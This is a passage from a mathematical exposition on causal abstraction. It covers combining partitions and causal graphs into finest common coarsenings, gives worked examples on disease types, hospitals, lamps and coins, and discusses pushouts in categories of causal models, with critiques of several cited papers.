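Englberger and Dhami describe a kind of causal abstraction with the same limitation, which they call *effect-focused*. It merges values that respond the same way to their causes, whether or not they have the same effects. The proportions of the fine values within a block must stay the same whatever happens to the causes. Suppose the region where people live influences which disease they catch, but types 1 and 2 are equally common in every region. A contagion probability of 0.4 is then correct for category 12 in every region, and it remains correct if a government moves people between regions. However, it is wrong for a laboratory animal that someone deliberately infects with type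 1.

If both models are effect-focused, their finest common coarsening is also effect-focused, provided that every fine value has some chance of occurring. The proof uses the same chains but a different argument. If the ratio of type 1 to type 2 is fixed, and so is the ratio of type 2 to type 3, then the ratio of type 1 to type 3 is also fixed, as long as type 2 sometimes occurs.

The result can fail when only one of the models is effect-focused. Toss a fair coin repeatedly and let the state be the last two tosses, with the older first: HH, HT, TH or TT. One model merges HT with TT, which have the same effects because only the newer toss remains in the next state. Another model merges TH with TT, which have different effects but are equally likely whatever happened before. Both merged processes are Markov chains.

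The two models' finest common coarsening merges HT, TH and TT, so it records only whether the last two tosses were both heads. When they were not, the chance that the next state is HH is 1/6 on average, because TH is one of three equally likely states and leads to HH half the time. But if the state was HH one step earlier, the latest toss must have been tails, and the chance is 0. The coarsening is therefore no longer a Markov chain, because its next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one.

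### Merged values without a definite effect

The theorem does not apply to total cholesterol, because the coarse model is not exact. Spirtes and Scheines give an example with invented numbers in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their example, HDL and LDL can each be high or low, independently of each other, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
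|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a heart disease risk of 0.8 or 0.1, compared with a population average of about 0.48. All four combinations have different risks, so no exact model that includes heart disease can merge any of them.

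As with types 1 and 2, a merger can be harmless for one effect but not for another. In a second version, Spirtes and Scheines let total cholesterol alone determine the risk of heart disease. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease that depends only on HDL is still indefinite.

Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to describe the effect of medium cholesterol in the first version. One could report the whole range of effects, assign probabilities to the underlying variables, or say that the effect is unknown. They call it misleading to report only one of the possible values, and warn that a randomised trial would do that. A trial with a drug that raises LDL would find a risk of 0.8, and nothing in the data would show that the result depended on the choice of drug.

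Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, develop the approach of assigning probabilities. They begin with their *abstract invariance condition*, which requires that any two fine states corresponding to the same coarse state lead to the same coarse values for every value of the noise. This is stricter than exactness, which only requires the probabilities to be equal. The chain argument works here too, so if the fine model satisfies the condition for A's grouping and for B's, it also satisfies it for their finest common coarsening, again assuming that every combination of values is possible.

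Total cholesterol and many other compressed representations used in practice violate the condition. Xia and Bareinboim therefore propose *projected abstractions*, which give a coarse intervention a definite meaning even when the condition fails. Their example has two insurance companies and three insurance plans. Claims have a 0.9 probability of approval under plans 1 and 3, and a 0.1 probability under plan 2. An analyst merges plans 1 and 2 as "cheap". The first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and the second company does the reverse.

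A projected abstraction splits the choice of plan into a visible part, whether the plan is cheap or expensive, and a hidden part, which of the cheap plans it is. It treats the hidden part as noise, so when someone sets the plan to "cheap", the model draws one of the two cheap plans at random, in the proportions in which the company normally sells them. The probability of approval is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for the first company's customers and 0.26 for the second's.

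In the fine model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The coarse model needs an extra arrow from the company to the approval because "cheap" means something different at each company. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way agrees with the fine model on every coarse question about observations, interventions and counterfactuals, as long as one interprets the coarse interventions as they do.

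That interpretation assumes that whoever intervenes will choose among the fine values in their usual proportions. This is reasonable if a customer asks the first company for a cheap plan. But if a regulator requires everyone to buy plan 2, the probability of approval is 0.1, not 0.74 or 0.26. For medium cholesterol, the usual proportions give a risk of about 0.61, but no single way of producing medium cholesterol would have that risk.

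A projected abstraction exists for any grouping, so two models can share one even if it isn't exact. The surgeon and the epidemiologist could even keep scarring in the shared model, with a probability of 0.3 for the group 1234. This is correct for the usual mixture of the four types, but the probability is 0.1 for two of the types and 0.5 for the other two.

### Observational and causal groupings

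Some pairs of partitions almost never cross-cut. Chalupka and colleagues compare two ways of grouping the images in their experiment. The *observational partition* merges images followed by the same distribution of neural responses when researchers only record what happens. The *causal partition* merges images that produce the same distribution when an experimenter chooses which image to show. The two can differ because a hidden factor may influence both the images and the responses.

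Under the *Causal Coarsening Theorem*, all probability distributions compatible with a given observational partition, except for a set of measure zero, have a causal partition that is a coarsening of the observational one. An exception occurs only if two images have different effects and the hidden factor's influence exactly cancels the difference. In all other cases, the finest common coarsening of the two partitions is the causal partition, and no chains merge anything further.

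This reduces the number of experiments researchers need. They can use observational data to group the images, test one image from each group, and merge the groups whose tested images have the same effect.

However, a set of measure zero can still contain the cases that matter. Chalupka and colleagues also note that almost no systems allow coarser exact models like those linking horizontal bars to pulses and vertical bars to rhythms. When researchers do find such models, and their effects combine independently, Chalupka and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of separate physical mechanisms.

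## When the models use different variables

So far, both models have had the same variables and differed only in how they grouped the values. But models can also group the variables themselves. One hospital might record a patient's disease and scars together as the "condition", while another records scars and recovery together as the "outcome". These groupings also cross-cut, because each hospital combines two variables that the other separates.

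### Merging the nodes of a graph

A model's causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Madaleno and colleagues define a *coarsening* as the result of merging nodes and keeping every arrow between nodes that remain separate, provided these arrows don't form a cycle. Their example is the path 1→2→3→4. Merging 3 with 4 gives the coarsening 1→2→34. Merging 2 with 4 would create a cycle, because the merged node would be both a cause and an effect of 3. Every merged node on this path must therefore consist of consecutive nodes, so a coarsening is determined by which of the three arrows lie inside merged nodes. This makes 2³ = 8 of the 15 partitions of the four nodes coarsenings.

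The ban on cycles reflects a problem with merging variables. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) gives a three-variable example in which merging the first and third leaves no acyclic model that exactly abstracts the original.

If merging variables creates no cycle, the coarser model can still predict correctly. A merged variable can have a separate value for every combination of its parts' values, so setting it is never ambiguous. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, prove that the merged graphs match the exact abstractions that leave out no variables and merge no values. But the coarser model loses the arrows between the parts, and its users can't set the parts separately.

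Researchers can arrive at cross-cutting graphs because they run different experiments. Madaleno and colleagues propose putting two variables in the same group if exactly the same interventions can affect them. Suppose one laboratory studies the path 1→2→3→4 by intervening on 3. This affects 3 and 4 but not 1 or 2, so the laboratory's groups are 12|34. Another laboratory intervenes separately on 2 and on 4. The first intervention affects 2, 3 and 4, and the second affects only 4, so its groups are 1|23|4. The overlaps between the two laboratories' groups link all four variables, so the only graph that both can reach by merging is a single node. If they pooled their experiments instead, they could separate all four variables.

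Their results on real data contain a similar chain. They tested a learning algorithm on 20 variables of a light tunnel, a laboratory device with coloured lights, rotating polarisers and sensors. When the algorithm treated five experiments separately, it found the eight correct groups. When it pooled them into two kinds of experiment, it found four groups but wrongly placed the reading of the first polariser's angle with two light sensors that the polarisers affect, instead of with the polarisers. The eight groups would otherwise have been finer than the four, but this error makes the two groupings cross-cut. Their finest common coarsening merges both polarisers with the two light sensors, so the effect of the polarisers on the light disappears from the graph.

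### Cycles force further merging

We can combine two partitions by taking the connected components of their overlap graph, but this may not be enough for causal graphs. Suppose a system has two unrelated causal relationships, a→b and c→d. One model merges a with d, which gives c→ad→b. Another merges b with c, which gives a→bc→d. Neither graph has a cycle. But if we make both merges, a→b becomes ad→bc and c→d becomes bc→ad, which form a cycle. The only partition coarser than ad|bc puts all four variables together, so the finest common coarsening of the two graphs is a single node with no arrows.

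Of the fifteen partitions of these four nodes, only ad|bc produces a cycle. Other graphs have more such partitions. If 1 affects 4 through both 2 and 3, merging 1 with 2 creates no cycle, and neither does merging 2 with 4. But doing both makes 3 an effect and a cause of the merged node 124, so 3 has to join it.

The finest common coarsening of two graphs can be computed in two steps:

1. Find the connected components of the overlap graph, make each one a node, and draw the arrows between them.
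2. Merge any nodes that can reach each other by following arrows.

To see why this works, let Q be any acyclic graph that both models can reach by merging. Each component from step 1 lies inside a single node of Q, for the same reason as before. If several components lie on a cycle, that cycle corresponds to a closed route in Q. Since Q has no cycles, the route stays inside one node, which must contain all of these components. Q therefore includes every merge that the procedure makes. The procedure's result is also acyclic, because nodes on a cycle can reach each other and step 2 would have merged them. Standard algorithms carry out step 2 in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows.

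Jenča and Sarkoci (2011), in *Linear extensions and order-preserving poset partitions*, give essentially the same construction for partially ordered sets. They combine the two orderings that the partitions induce, add whatever follows by transitivity, and merge any elements that now come both before and after each other. An acyclic graph becomes a partially ordered set if we place each node before all the nodes it can reach, and the allowed partitions are then the same.

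Madaleno and colleagues prove that the coarsenings of any causal graph form a lattice. They also call it a sublattice of the partitions of the nodes, which is wrong in general because the finest common coarsening is not always the plain one from step 1. The graph with edges a→b and c→d is a counterexample. Their proof shows that the overlaps of two coarsenings form another coarsening, and that merging all the nodes into one always gives a coarsening. For a finite graph, this guarantees that a finest common coarsening exists, but not that it is the plain one.

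Their example, a path, does satisfy the stronger claim, because combining groups of consecutive nodes always gives groups of consecutive nodes. The mistake does not undermine their learning algorithm, which starts with all the variables in one node and repeatedly splits nodes, so it never has to combine two coarsenings. *A survey of congruences and quotients of partially ordered sets* (Williams, 2023) makes the same distinction between a lattice and a sublattice for partially ordered sets.

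### Merging variables and values together

A coarser model can also drop variables. Schooltink and Zennaro discuss a model in which smoking and air pollution both leave tar in the lungs, and the tar causes lung cancer and shortness of breath. Suppose nobody can measure the tar. Merging it with smoking or pollution would prevent people from setting those two independently, and merging it with either illness would make that illness a cause of the other. Schooltink and Zennaro therefore allow a model to drop the tar, as long as it marks the two illnesses as having a hidden common cause.

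But the order of these operations matters. Once a model has merged tar with smoking, a coarser model can't drop tar and keep only the smoking variable. Setting the merged variable also sets the amount of tar, so the value "smoker" would cover people with different amounts of tar and different risks of cancer.

Dropping a variable that has no effects causes no such problem, so the two hospitals are a simpler case. Their patients have the six disease types from before, which affect both scarring and recovery. The north hospital's model has a recovery variable and a condition variable, which combines type with scarring and so has twelve values. The south hospital's model has a type variable and an outcome variable, which combines scarring with recovery and so has four values. Both models distinguish all 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 states.

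Suppose that the hospitals want a shared model that is a constructive abstraction of both, so each of its variables must come from a separate group of each hospital's variables. A patient must also end up in the same shared state whichever hospital's records are used. They have at least two options:

| Shared model | Variables | States | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and recovery | 2 | 12 | type → recovery |
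| Everything together | 1 | 24 | none |

In the first option, both hospitals ignore the scarring, the north hospital in its condition variable and the south hospital in its outcome variable. The shared model correctly predicts that changing the type from 1 to 5 raises the probability of recovery from 0.3 to 0.8, but it omits scarring.

For the second option, each hospital merges its two variables into one. The shared model keeps every statistic, such as the probability that a patient has type 5, has scars and recovers, which is 1/6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.12. But its only intervention sets type, scars and recovery all at once, so it can't predict what changing the type would do.

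Neither option can be reduced to the other. The model with type and recovery has only 12 states, and merging states can't produce 24. The model with everything together has only one variable, but type and recovery would each need a separate group of variables.

No other common coarsening can be reduced to both options either. Such a model would need at least two variables and would have to distinguish all 24 states. The north hospital's model has only two variables, so each new variable would have to come from one of them and keep all its values. The new variables would therefore be condition and recovery under different names. By the same argument for the other hospital's model, they would also be type and outcome. This is impossible because condition depends on both type and scarring, whereas type does not involve scarring and outcome does not involve type. The hospitals' models therefore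 have no finest common coarsening. Whether they have a pushout, the category-theory version of this idea, depends on which maps between models one allows.

Merging only variables, or only the values of matched variables, gives a unique finest result. When the hospitals can do both, they may have to choose between keeping more states and more variables. If they keep every state, they lose all the arrows because their models allow different interventions. The north hospital's model allows interventions on type and scarring together, or on recovery. The south hospital's model allows interventions on type, or on scarring and recovery together. The only intervention that both models can describe in full detail is setting all three variables.

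Requiring the shared model to be causally nontrivial would settle the hospitals' choice. If the model has two variables that can vary, one must depend only on the type and the other only on recovery. The finest such model therefore has type and recovery as its variables.

But that requirement does not always leave a single best model. In the system with a→b and c→d, the two models were c→ad→b and a→bc→d. If coarsening can also drop variables and merge values, both models reduce to a→b by ignoring c and d, or to c→d by ignoring a and b, and each result is causally nontrivial. A common coarsening that reduces to both a→b and c→d would have to distinguish all the states of all four variables, so it could merge variables but not values. The only candidates are ad|bc, which has a cycle, and the single node, which has too few variables.

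### Recoding without losing states

Two models can have no arrow in common even when they contain exactly the same information. Suppose a room has two lamps with independent switches. One model uses the variables x and y for whether the left and right lamps are on. Another, following the example from Zaghw and colleagues, uses x XOR y for whether the lamps differ and y for whether the right lamp is on.

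The two models can still have different arrows. If the left lamp is on 90% of the time, the lamps differ with probability 0.1 when we turn the right lamp on and 0.9 when we turn it off. The model with x XOR y therefore needs an arrow from the right lamp to "differ", while the model with x and y has no arrows. Both models are correct, because the arrows depend on which variables a model uses.

A shared constructive model can't have two variables that vary, because each would have to depend on only one lamp and only one variable of the recoded model. The right lamp meets this condition, but the left lamp depends on both recoded variables. The finest common coarsening is therefore a single variable with four values. It keeps every state but loses the arrow and the ability to set one lamp without the other. The model with type and recovery instead keeps an arrow and loses half of the states.

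In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth compares two descriptions of a fluid. The *Lagrangian* description tracks the position and momentum of every particle, while the *Eulerian* description tracks the density of mass and momentum at every place. Wentworth treats the two as equivalent, but their causal graphs are very different. Each place in the Eulerian description interacts only with nearby places, whereas any particle in the Lagrangian description might collide with any other, depending on their positions.

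If the particles are identical, these two descriptions share no constructive model with two variables that vary. Each variable in such a model would have to depend only on its own group of particles and also be computable from the densities. Swapping a particle in the group with one outside it leaves the densities unchanged, so it must leave the variable unchanged too. This is true whatever the outside particle's state, so the variable can't depend on any particle in its group.

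### Abstractions that are not constructive

These results depend on the rule that each coarse variable must have its own separate group of finer variables. If Beckers and Halpern's conjecture is true, an abstraction must follow this rule whenever every coarse intervention has a fine counterpart.

Wentworth offered the fluid as an objection. A standard fluid model is a constructive abstraction of the Eulerian description but not of the Lagrangian one, because particles move around and no fixed group of them determines the density in a given region. If the two descriptions are equivalent, it seems odd that the fluid model is a proper abstraction of only one of them.

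Wentworth later withdrew the example after finding that it did not meet Beckers and Halpern's definition of an abstraction. It can't be a strong abstraction because setting the density in one region while leaving other regions free has no counterpart in the particle model. Placing ten particles in the region would not set its density unless the positions of all the other particles were also fixed, since some of them might be there too.

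Wentworth then proposed another counterexample, in which the detailed model randomly permutes some variables and the simpler model leaves them in order. In a small version, two displays show two quantities, and a random switch determines which display shows which. The simpler model leaves out the switch and gives each quantity its own reading.

To set the reading for one quantity, someone can fix the switch and then set the display that shows that quantity. Every intervention in the simpler model therefore has a counterpart, and fixing the switch alone changes neither reading. This makes the abstraction strong, but it is not constructive, because working out either reading requires knowing the switch's position, so the readings don't have separate groups of variables.

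Wentworth doubted that any other map between the two models would be constructive, but gave no proof. In the small version, no such map exists. The switch can belong to only one group, so at least one quantity would have to match its reading without using the switch. That fails whenever the display shows the other quantity. Beckers and Halpern's conjecture is false as worded, unless their unspecified technical conditions exclude such switches.

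Englberger and Dhami offer two further counterexamples. In the first, two variables form a plane, and the concepts of interest lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the axes. In the second, three concepts lie along three directions in the same plane. They were motivated partly by neural networks, where a concept often corresponds to a direction across many neurons and there may be more concepts than neurons.

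But neither example is a strong abstraction under Beckers and Halpern's definition, which requires a fine intervention to set fine variables to fixed values. Setting one of the original variables moves the state onto a line parallel to an axis, whereas setting one of the tilted concepts would require moving it onto a tilted line. Setting original variables can't do this without also fixing the other concept. In the example with three concepts, the concepts also can't all be set independently, because the positions along any two of the directions determine the position along the third. These examples count against the conjecture only if we allow interventions that set combinations of variables, such as "make the sum equal to 5".

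Allowing such interventions would let models use the concepts that scientists care about, even when those concepts don't match separate groups of variables. It would also make the two descriptions of the lamps versions of one another, so their shared model could keep two variables instead of one.

The drawback is that some interventions become ambiguous. In the model with x and y, "make the lamps match" could mean turning both on or turning both off. To predict what happens to the right lamp, we need to know how likely each is. This problem arises in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) when it defines counterfactual probabilities for abstract models. The paper reports the conclusion of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, that any precise answer to such questions depends on ad hoc assumptions. The recoded model avoids the ambiguity only by adding a rule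 that the left lamp changes and the right one stays as it is.

We could instead drop the requirement that every coarse intervention has a fine counterpart. Beckers and Halpern describe an object with a mass, a velocity and a height, and a coarse model containing its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on the mass, so the abstraction is not constructive. It is not strong either, because changing the mass alone would change the energies, but their definition treats that change as no intervention on the coarse model. They get a valid abstraction by allowing only interventions that set all three fine variables together. Interventions on the coarse model must then set both energies together.

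The hospitals could use the same approach to keep type, scarring and recovery as three separate variables. But if they allowed only interventions that both models can describe in full detail, they would have to set all three or none, which for interventions would be no better than having a single variable.

Lorenz and Tull prove that constructive abstractions with separate groups are equivalent to a consistent way of translating interventions on the coarse variables into interventions on the fine ones. Anyone who wants to act on a coarse model's predictions needs such a translation, which makes the constructive rule attractive despite its drawbacks.

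### Comparing only the variables in common

Another approach is to compare two models directly, without building a third. This is easiest when they have the same variables. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, consider two populations whose models share their variables, graph and interventions and differ only in some known mechanisms. For example, a treatment tested in city hospitals might work differently in a rural area with older patients. The researchers look for a single map that turns all of one model's predictions into the other's. When no exact map exists, they use the error of the best approximate one to calculate a range for each prediction.

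Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, considers models that share only some of their variables. Two models are equivalent if they agree on all the essential causal information that can be expressed using their common variables. For example, suppose one model has only the equation E = C, and another has D = C and E = D. They are equivalent with respect to C and E because the extra step through D does not change how C affects E.

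The number of routes between two variables doesn't matter either. Suppose one model has E = 2C, and another has A = C, B = C and E = A + B. In the second model, changing C from 0 to 1 raises E from 0 to 2 only if both A and B change. Beckers therefore compares the effects of sets of variables as well as those of single variables. Equivalent models must have the same causal relations among their common variables, and the same values of the causes must be enough to bring about the same values of the effects. Two models with exactly the same variables are equivalent only if they are identical.

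This approach gives stable conclusions when researchers add or remove variables they don't care about, but it requires the models to share variables. The surgeon's and the epidemiologist's models both have a disease variable, but it has a different set of possible values in each, so the only variable the models share is recovery. One variable can't express a causal relationship, so the comparison would miss that both models contain the effect of the disease on recovery.

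The two hospitals' models are harder to compare because they have no variables in common: condition and recovery are different variables from type and outcome. The models therefore cannot conflict, but the same would be true of two models of unrelated systems. Beckers notes that one could compare models using more general maps between their values, and leaves the corresponding notions of equivalence to future work. For the hospitals, such maps would have to extract the type from the condition and recovery from the outcome, so someone would have to find the shared model with type and recovery before comparing the two.

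## Pushouts of abstraction maps

In category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them, a *pushout* is a general way to combine two descriptions of the same thing. The definition applies to sets, graphs and causal models, but we must first decide what counts as a map from one model to another. For the two hospitals, this decision determines whether a pushout exists.

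### Categories and pushouts

A *category* consists of objects and *morphisms*, which are arrows from one object to another. An arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z must combine into an arrow from X to Z. When three arrows follow one another, the result must not depend on which two are combined first. Every object also has an identity arrow to itself, and combining it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) gives the example of vector spaces, with linear functions as morphisms. Sets and the functions between them also form a category.

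Suppose a shared object M has a morphism f to A and a morphism g to B. A pushout of f and g is an object P, with morphisms p from A to P and q from B to P, that meets two conditions:

1. Going from M to P through A gives the same result as going through B.
2. If x from A to T and y from B to T also agree on M, there is exactly one morphism t from P to T such that p followed by t is x, and q followed by t is y.

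The second condition is the *universal property*.

For the surgeon and the epidemiologist, M is the set of six disease types, f gives the surgeon's category and g gives the epidemiologist's. Suppose T is a set of hospital wards, and each specialist writes a rule that assigns patients to wards using only their own categories. If the two rules always agree, they must send types 1 to 4 to the same ward, because overlapping categories link these types. The rules therefore amount to a choice of ward for each of two blocks, 1234 and 56. These blocks are the pushout, and t is the choice of wards. T can include a ward that receives no patients, so it need not be a coarsening.

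The same argument works for any two functions that reach every element of A and B. Each state s in M links the block f(s) to the block g(s), and these links form the overlap graph. If x and y agree on M, they give linked blocks the same value, so they are constant on each connected component. The only possible t gives each component that value. The pushout is therefore the set of components, which is the finest common coarsening. Fong and Spivak describe pushouts of finite sets in the same way, including for functions that miss some elements. An element that no state reaches forms its own component.

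### Uniqueness and labels

Two pushouts of the same morphisms can differ only in how they name things. If P and P′ are both pushouts, the universal property of P gives exactly one compatible morphism t from P to P′, and that of P′ gives exactly one compatible morphism t′ from P′ to P. Applying t and then t′ gives a compatible morphism from P to itself. The identity on P is also compatible, so by uniqueness the two are equal, and t′ undoes t. By the same argument, t undoes t′.

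This is a stronger result than P and P′ having the same number of elements. If one clerk stores the shared disease categories as "X" and "Y" and another stores them as "0" and "1", there is exactly one correct translation, because each patient's category must stay the same. Renaming the surgeon's categories or the six types makes no difference either, since the definition uses only morphisms, not the elements of a set. The definition therefore also makes sense for causal models, where a morphism must preserve more than a function between sets does.

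### Why the models need a link

The shared object M specifies which states of A and B can occur together. Without it, the answer can be ambiguous. Suppose A and B are each a record of a fair coin toss, with the values heads and tails. They could have at least three different relationships:

| Relationship between the records | Pairs that can occur | Pushout |
|---|---|---|
| Same coin, same labels | heads–heads, tails–tails | Two values, matching heads with heads |
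| Same coin, one record has its labels swapped | heads–tails, tails–heads | Two values, matching heads with tails |
| Two separate coins | All four | One value |

A and B themselves are the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from them alone which answer is right.

A list of the pairs that can occur together works as the link in place of a finer model, because the overlap graph depends only on those pairs. For the specialists, using the five pairs of overlapping categories as M gives the same pushout as using the six types.

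Partitions of a single set already have this link, since every block is a group of the set's own elements. We can treat them as a category with one morphism from each partition to every coarser one and no others, so two partitions can be matched in at most one way. Fong and Spivak note that in an ordering like this, the pushout does not depend on the choice of M.

If we remove M and the requirement to agree on it, the definition of a pushout becomes that of a *coproduct*. The coproduct of two sets places them side by side without merging any elements. Two causal models often have no coproduct.

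### Models on one causal graph

*Causal Theories* (Fong, 2012) studies a category in which all the models have the same causal graph. A model gives each variable a set of values and a mechanism, which specifies the variable's probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. A morphism translates each variable's values in one model into values of the same variable in another. It must be exact for each variable, meaning that translating the causes and then applying the second model's mechanism gives the same probabilities as applying the first model's mechanism and then translating the effect.

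The translation can't be random, because a morphism must also give the same result whether one copies a value before or after translating it. Suppose a value had probability p of being translated to heads. Copying the value and then translating each copy separately would give two heads with probability p², while translating it and then copying the result would give two heads with probability p. These are equal only if p is 0 or 1. Fong proves that every morphism consists of a *coarse-graining*, which merges values, followed by an *embedding*, which may add new ones.

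The category has a *terminal* object, meaning an object to which every object has exactly one morphism. This is the trivial model, in which every variable has a single value. It is the causal counterpart of the single block and a common coarsening of any two models.

An *initial* object would have exactly one morphism to every object. Fong proves that no such model exists, using a model in which every variable is a separate fair coin. It is enough to follow one of the variables:

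1. Suppose an initial model had a single morphism θ to the coin model. Since heads and tails each have probability 1/2, θ must send some values to heads and others to tails.
2. Swapping heads and tails is a morphism from the coin model to itself.
3. Following θ by the swap gives another morphism from the initial model to the coin model. It differs from θ, so θ was not the only one.

A *product* reverses the arrows of a coproduct. It is an object X with a morphism to each of two objects, such that any other object with morphisms to both has exactly one compatible morphism to X. Fong shows that the coin model has no product with itself:

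1. Suppose X were the product. Map a coin to both of the original coins without changing it. The compatible morphism to X must send heads to a value that stands for heads on both coins, and tails to a value that stands for tails on both.
2. These two values each have probability 1/2, so every other value of X has probability 0.
3. Now map the coin to the first original coin unchanged and to the second with heads and tails swapped. The compatible morphism must send heads to a value of X that stands for heads on the first coin and tails on the second. That value would need a probability of 1/2, but it has probability 0.

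A pair of independent coins is not the categorical product of the two coins, because the pair has four outcomes with probability 1/4 each and a morphism from one coin can reach at most two of them.

Fong shows that coproducts do not always exist, using the trivial model and a model in which each variable is a random number between 0 and 1. In a coproduct of the two, the trivial model's only value would map to a value v with probability 1, so almost every number would also have to map to v. Consider a third model with two values, one with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. For any number n, we can send n to the value with probability 0, and send all other numbers and the trivial model's value to the value with probability 1. The coproduct can have a morphism compatible with these maps only if n does not map to v. Since this holds for every n, no number can map to v, which contradicts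 the requirement that almost every number does.

Coproducts can fail to exist even for finite models, such as the coin model. Suppose the coin model had a coproduct with itself. The coproduct would have to keep heads and tails apart for each coin, and the same two values would carry all the probability for both coins, so it would match heads on the first coin with either heads or tails on the second. If it matched heads with heads, it would have no compatible morphism to a third coin when the first coin is mapped there unchanged and the second is mapped with heads and tails swapped. If it matched heads with tails, it would have no compatible morphism when both coins are mapped unchanged.

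### Pushouts of two coarse-grainings

Fong suggests that similar arguments probably rule out other *limits* and *colimits*, the families of constructions that include products and pushouts respectively. But if A and B are coarse-grainings of the same finite model M, on the same graph, they always have a pushout, because M determines how their values match. This removes the ambiguity that rules out a coproduct.

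We construct the pushout P by taking the pushout of sets separately for each variable. By the exactness theorem, each variable in P then has a definite mechanism. The theorem requires A and B to be correct for every combination of causes, including those that never occur naturally, and Fong's definition of a morphism guarantees this.

We still need to check the universal property. Suppose T is another model on the same graph, with morphisms from A and B that agree on M. For each variable, there is exactly one compatible function from P's values to T's, because P's values form a pushout of sets. These functions must also respect the mechanisms. For any combination of causes in P, some combination in M maps to it, because coarse-grainings reach every value. Translating M's probabilities for the effect into P gives P's probabilities, and translating them on into T gives T's, since M has a morphism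 to each. The functions from P to T therefore turn P's probabilities into T's, as a morphism must. The same reasoning shows that the maps from A and B to P are morphisms.

For the six diseases, the pushout is the shared model from before, in which only the disease group and recovery can vary.

Fong's suggestion is still correct for pushouts in general, because morphisms can also add values. Suppose M describes patients who take neither of two drugs and recover with probability 1/2. Model A adds the option of taking drug X, and model B adds the option of drug Y. Nobody currently takes either drug, and neither drug changes the recovery rate by itself. Neither model specifies what would happen to a patient who took both.

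A pushout would need exactly one compatible morphism to every model that fills this gap. Patients who take both drugs always recover in one such model, never recover in another, and recover half the time in a third. To fit the first two, the pushout would have to give these patients new outcomes that could translate into either recovery or non-recovery. To fit the third, new outcomes with a total probability of 1/2 would have to translate into recovery and the rest into non-recovery. But swapping the two groups of outcomes would work equally well, so the morphism would not be unique, and these models therefore have no pushout.

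### A category with all pushouts

In *Topos Causal Models*, Mahadevan (2025) claims that a category of causal models has all limits and colimits, which would include all pushouts. The argument combines each pair of corresponding functions in two causal models separately, and relies on sets having all limits and colimits. Mahadevan gives the proof for *pullbacks*, which are pushouts with the arrows reversed, and says the proof for pushouts is similar.

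This assumes that someone has already decided which functions correspond. The north hospital's condition variable combines type and scarring, and no variable in the south hospital's model corresponds to it. Even when the variables match, working function by function may not produce a causal model. In the two-drug case, A and B together cover three treatments: neither drug, X alone and Y alone. A function can have only these three inputs, but a causal model in which people can set each drug separately must also specify a result for taking both.

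Later in the paper, Mahadevan treats a model as a single function from all the noise to all the other variables (the outcomes). A morphism from one model to another translates the noise and the outcomes separately. Translating the noise and then applying the second model's function must give the same result as applying the first model's function and then translating the outcome. This category does have all pushouts, because one can combine the noise sets separately from the outcome sets.

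But these morphisms don't have to preserve the variables or the effects of interventions. For example, we could merge disease types 1 and 5 while keeping recovery as an outcome. If we keep the noise unchanged and define the new model's function as the old one followed by the merger, the condition holds automatically. Yet setting the disease to the merged type could mean a recovery rate of either 0.3 or 0.8. So a pushout in this category need not predict interventions correctly.

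### Categories with different variables

Three other works define morphisms between models with different variables and keep track of which variables correspond. In the category of Rischel and Weichwald, an object is a finite causal model with its own graph. A morphism contains three things:

- an assignment of every fine variable to a coarse variable;
- a function that computes each coarse variable from its group of fine variables;
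- a probability distribution over fine values for each coarse value, which specifies how to carry out an intervention on the coarse variable.

In Rischel and Weichwald's category, a morphism can predict incorrectly, so two models with the same variables and values but different mechanisms are isomorphic. A pushout would therefore not determine the mechanisms. Rischel and Weichwald measure a morphism's error and prove a bound on how errors accumulate when morphisms are composed.

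Even if we allow only morphisms with zero error, the two specialists might not have a pushout, because the morphisms also specify how to carry out interventions. Suppose the surgeon always uses type 1 to produce category 12 and type 4 to produce category 34, while the epidemiologist uses types 1 and 4 for categories 1 and 4. The specialists could then agree to produce the shared category 1234 by always using type 1, or by always using type 4. This gives two common coarsenings with different instructions, and no single common coarsening reduces to both. The problem disappears if each specialist uses the types in their usual proportions, because the only instruction consistent with both models is then an equal mixture of all four types.

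Englberger and Dhami also define an object as a causal model with its own graph. A morphism specifies which group of fine variables each coarse variable represents and how to merge the group's values, and the two models' predictions must match exactly. They observe that such morphisms can be combined and so form a category, but don't discuss pushouts. Lorenz and Tull report that this definition needs to be corrected. The corrected version is a stricter form of constructive abstraction, in which each coarse mechanism must also correspond to a suitable part of the fine model.

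Lorenz and Tull's objects are models, each paired with a set of queries, such as the distribution of recovery when someone sets the type. One of their two main kinds of abstraction translates each coarse query into a fine one and each fine value into a coarse one. Answering the fine query and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the inputs and answering the coarse query. Constructive abstractions are of this kind. Lorenz and Tull prove that abstractions of each kind can be combined, but leave fully developing a category of models to future work.

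The five approaches compare as follows:

| Work | Can the models have different variables? | Does a morphism record the groups of variables? | Must predictions under intervention match? | Pushouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong | No | Each variable matches itself | Yes | Exist for coarse-grainings of a finite model, but not in general |
| Mahadevan, single-function version | Yes | No | No | Always exist |
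| Rischel and Weichwald | Yes | Yes | No, but they measure the error | Not discussed |
| Englberger and Dhami | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not discussed |
| Lorenz and Tull, constructive abstractions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not discussed |

### The two hospitals again

Both hospitals' models are abstractions of a model M with separate variables for type, scarring and recovery. In M, type affects the other two. The north hospital groups type with scarring, and the south hospital groups scarring with recovery.

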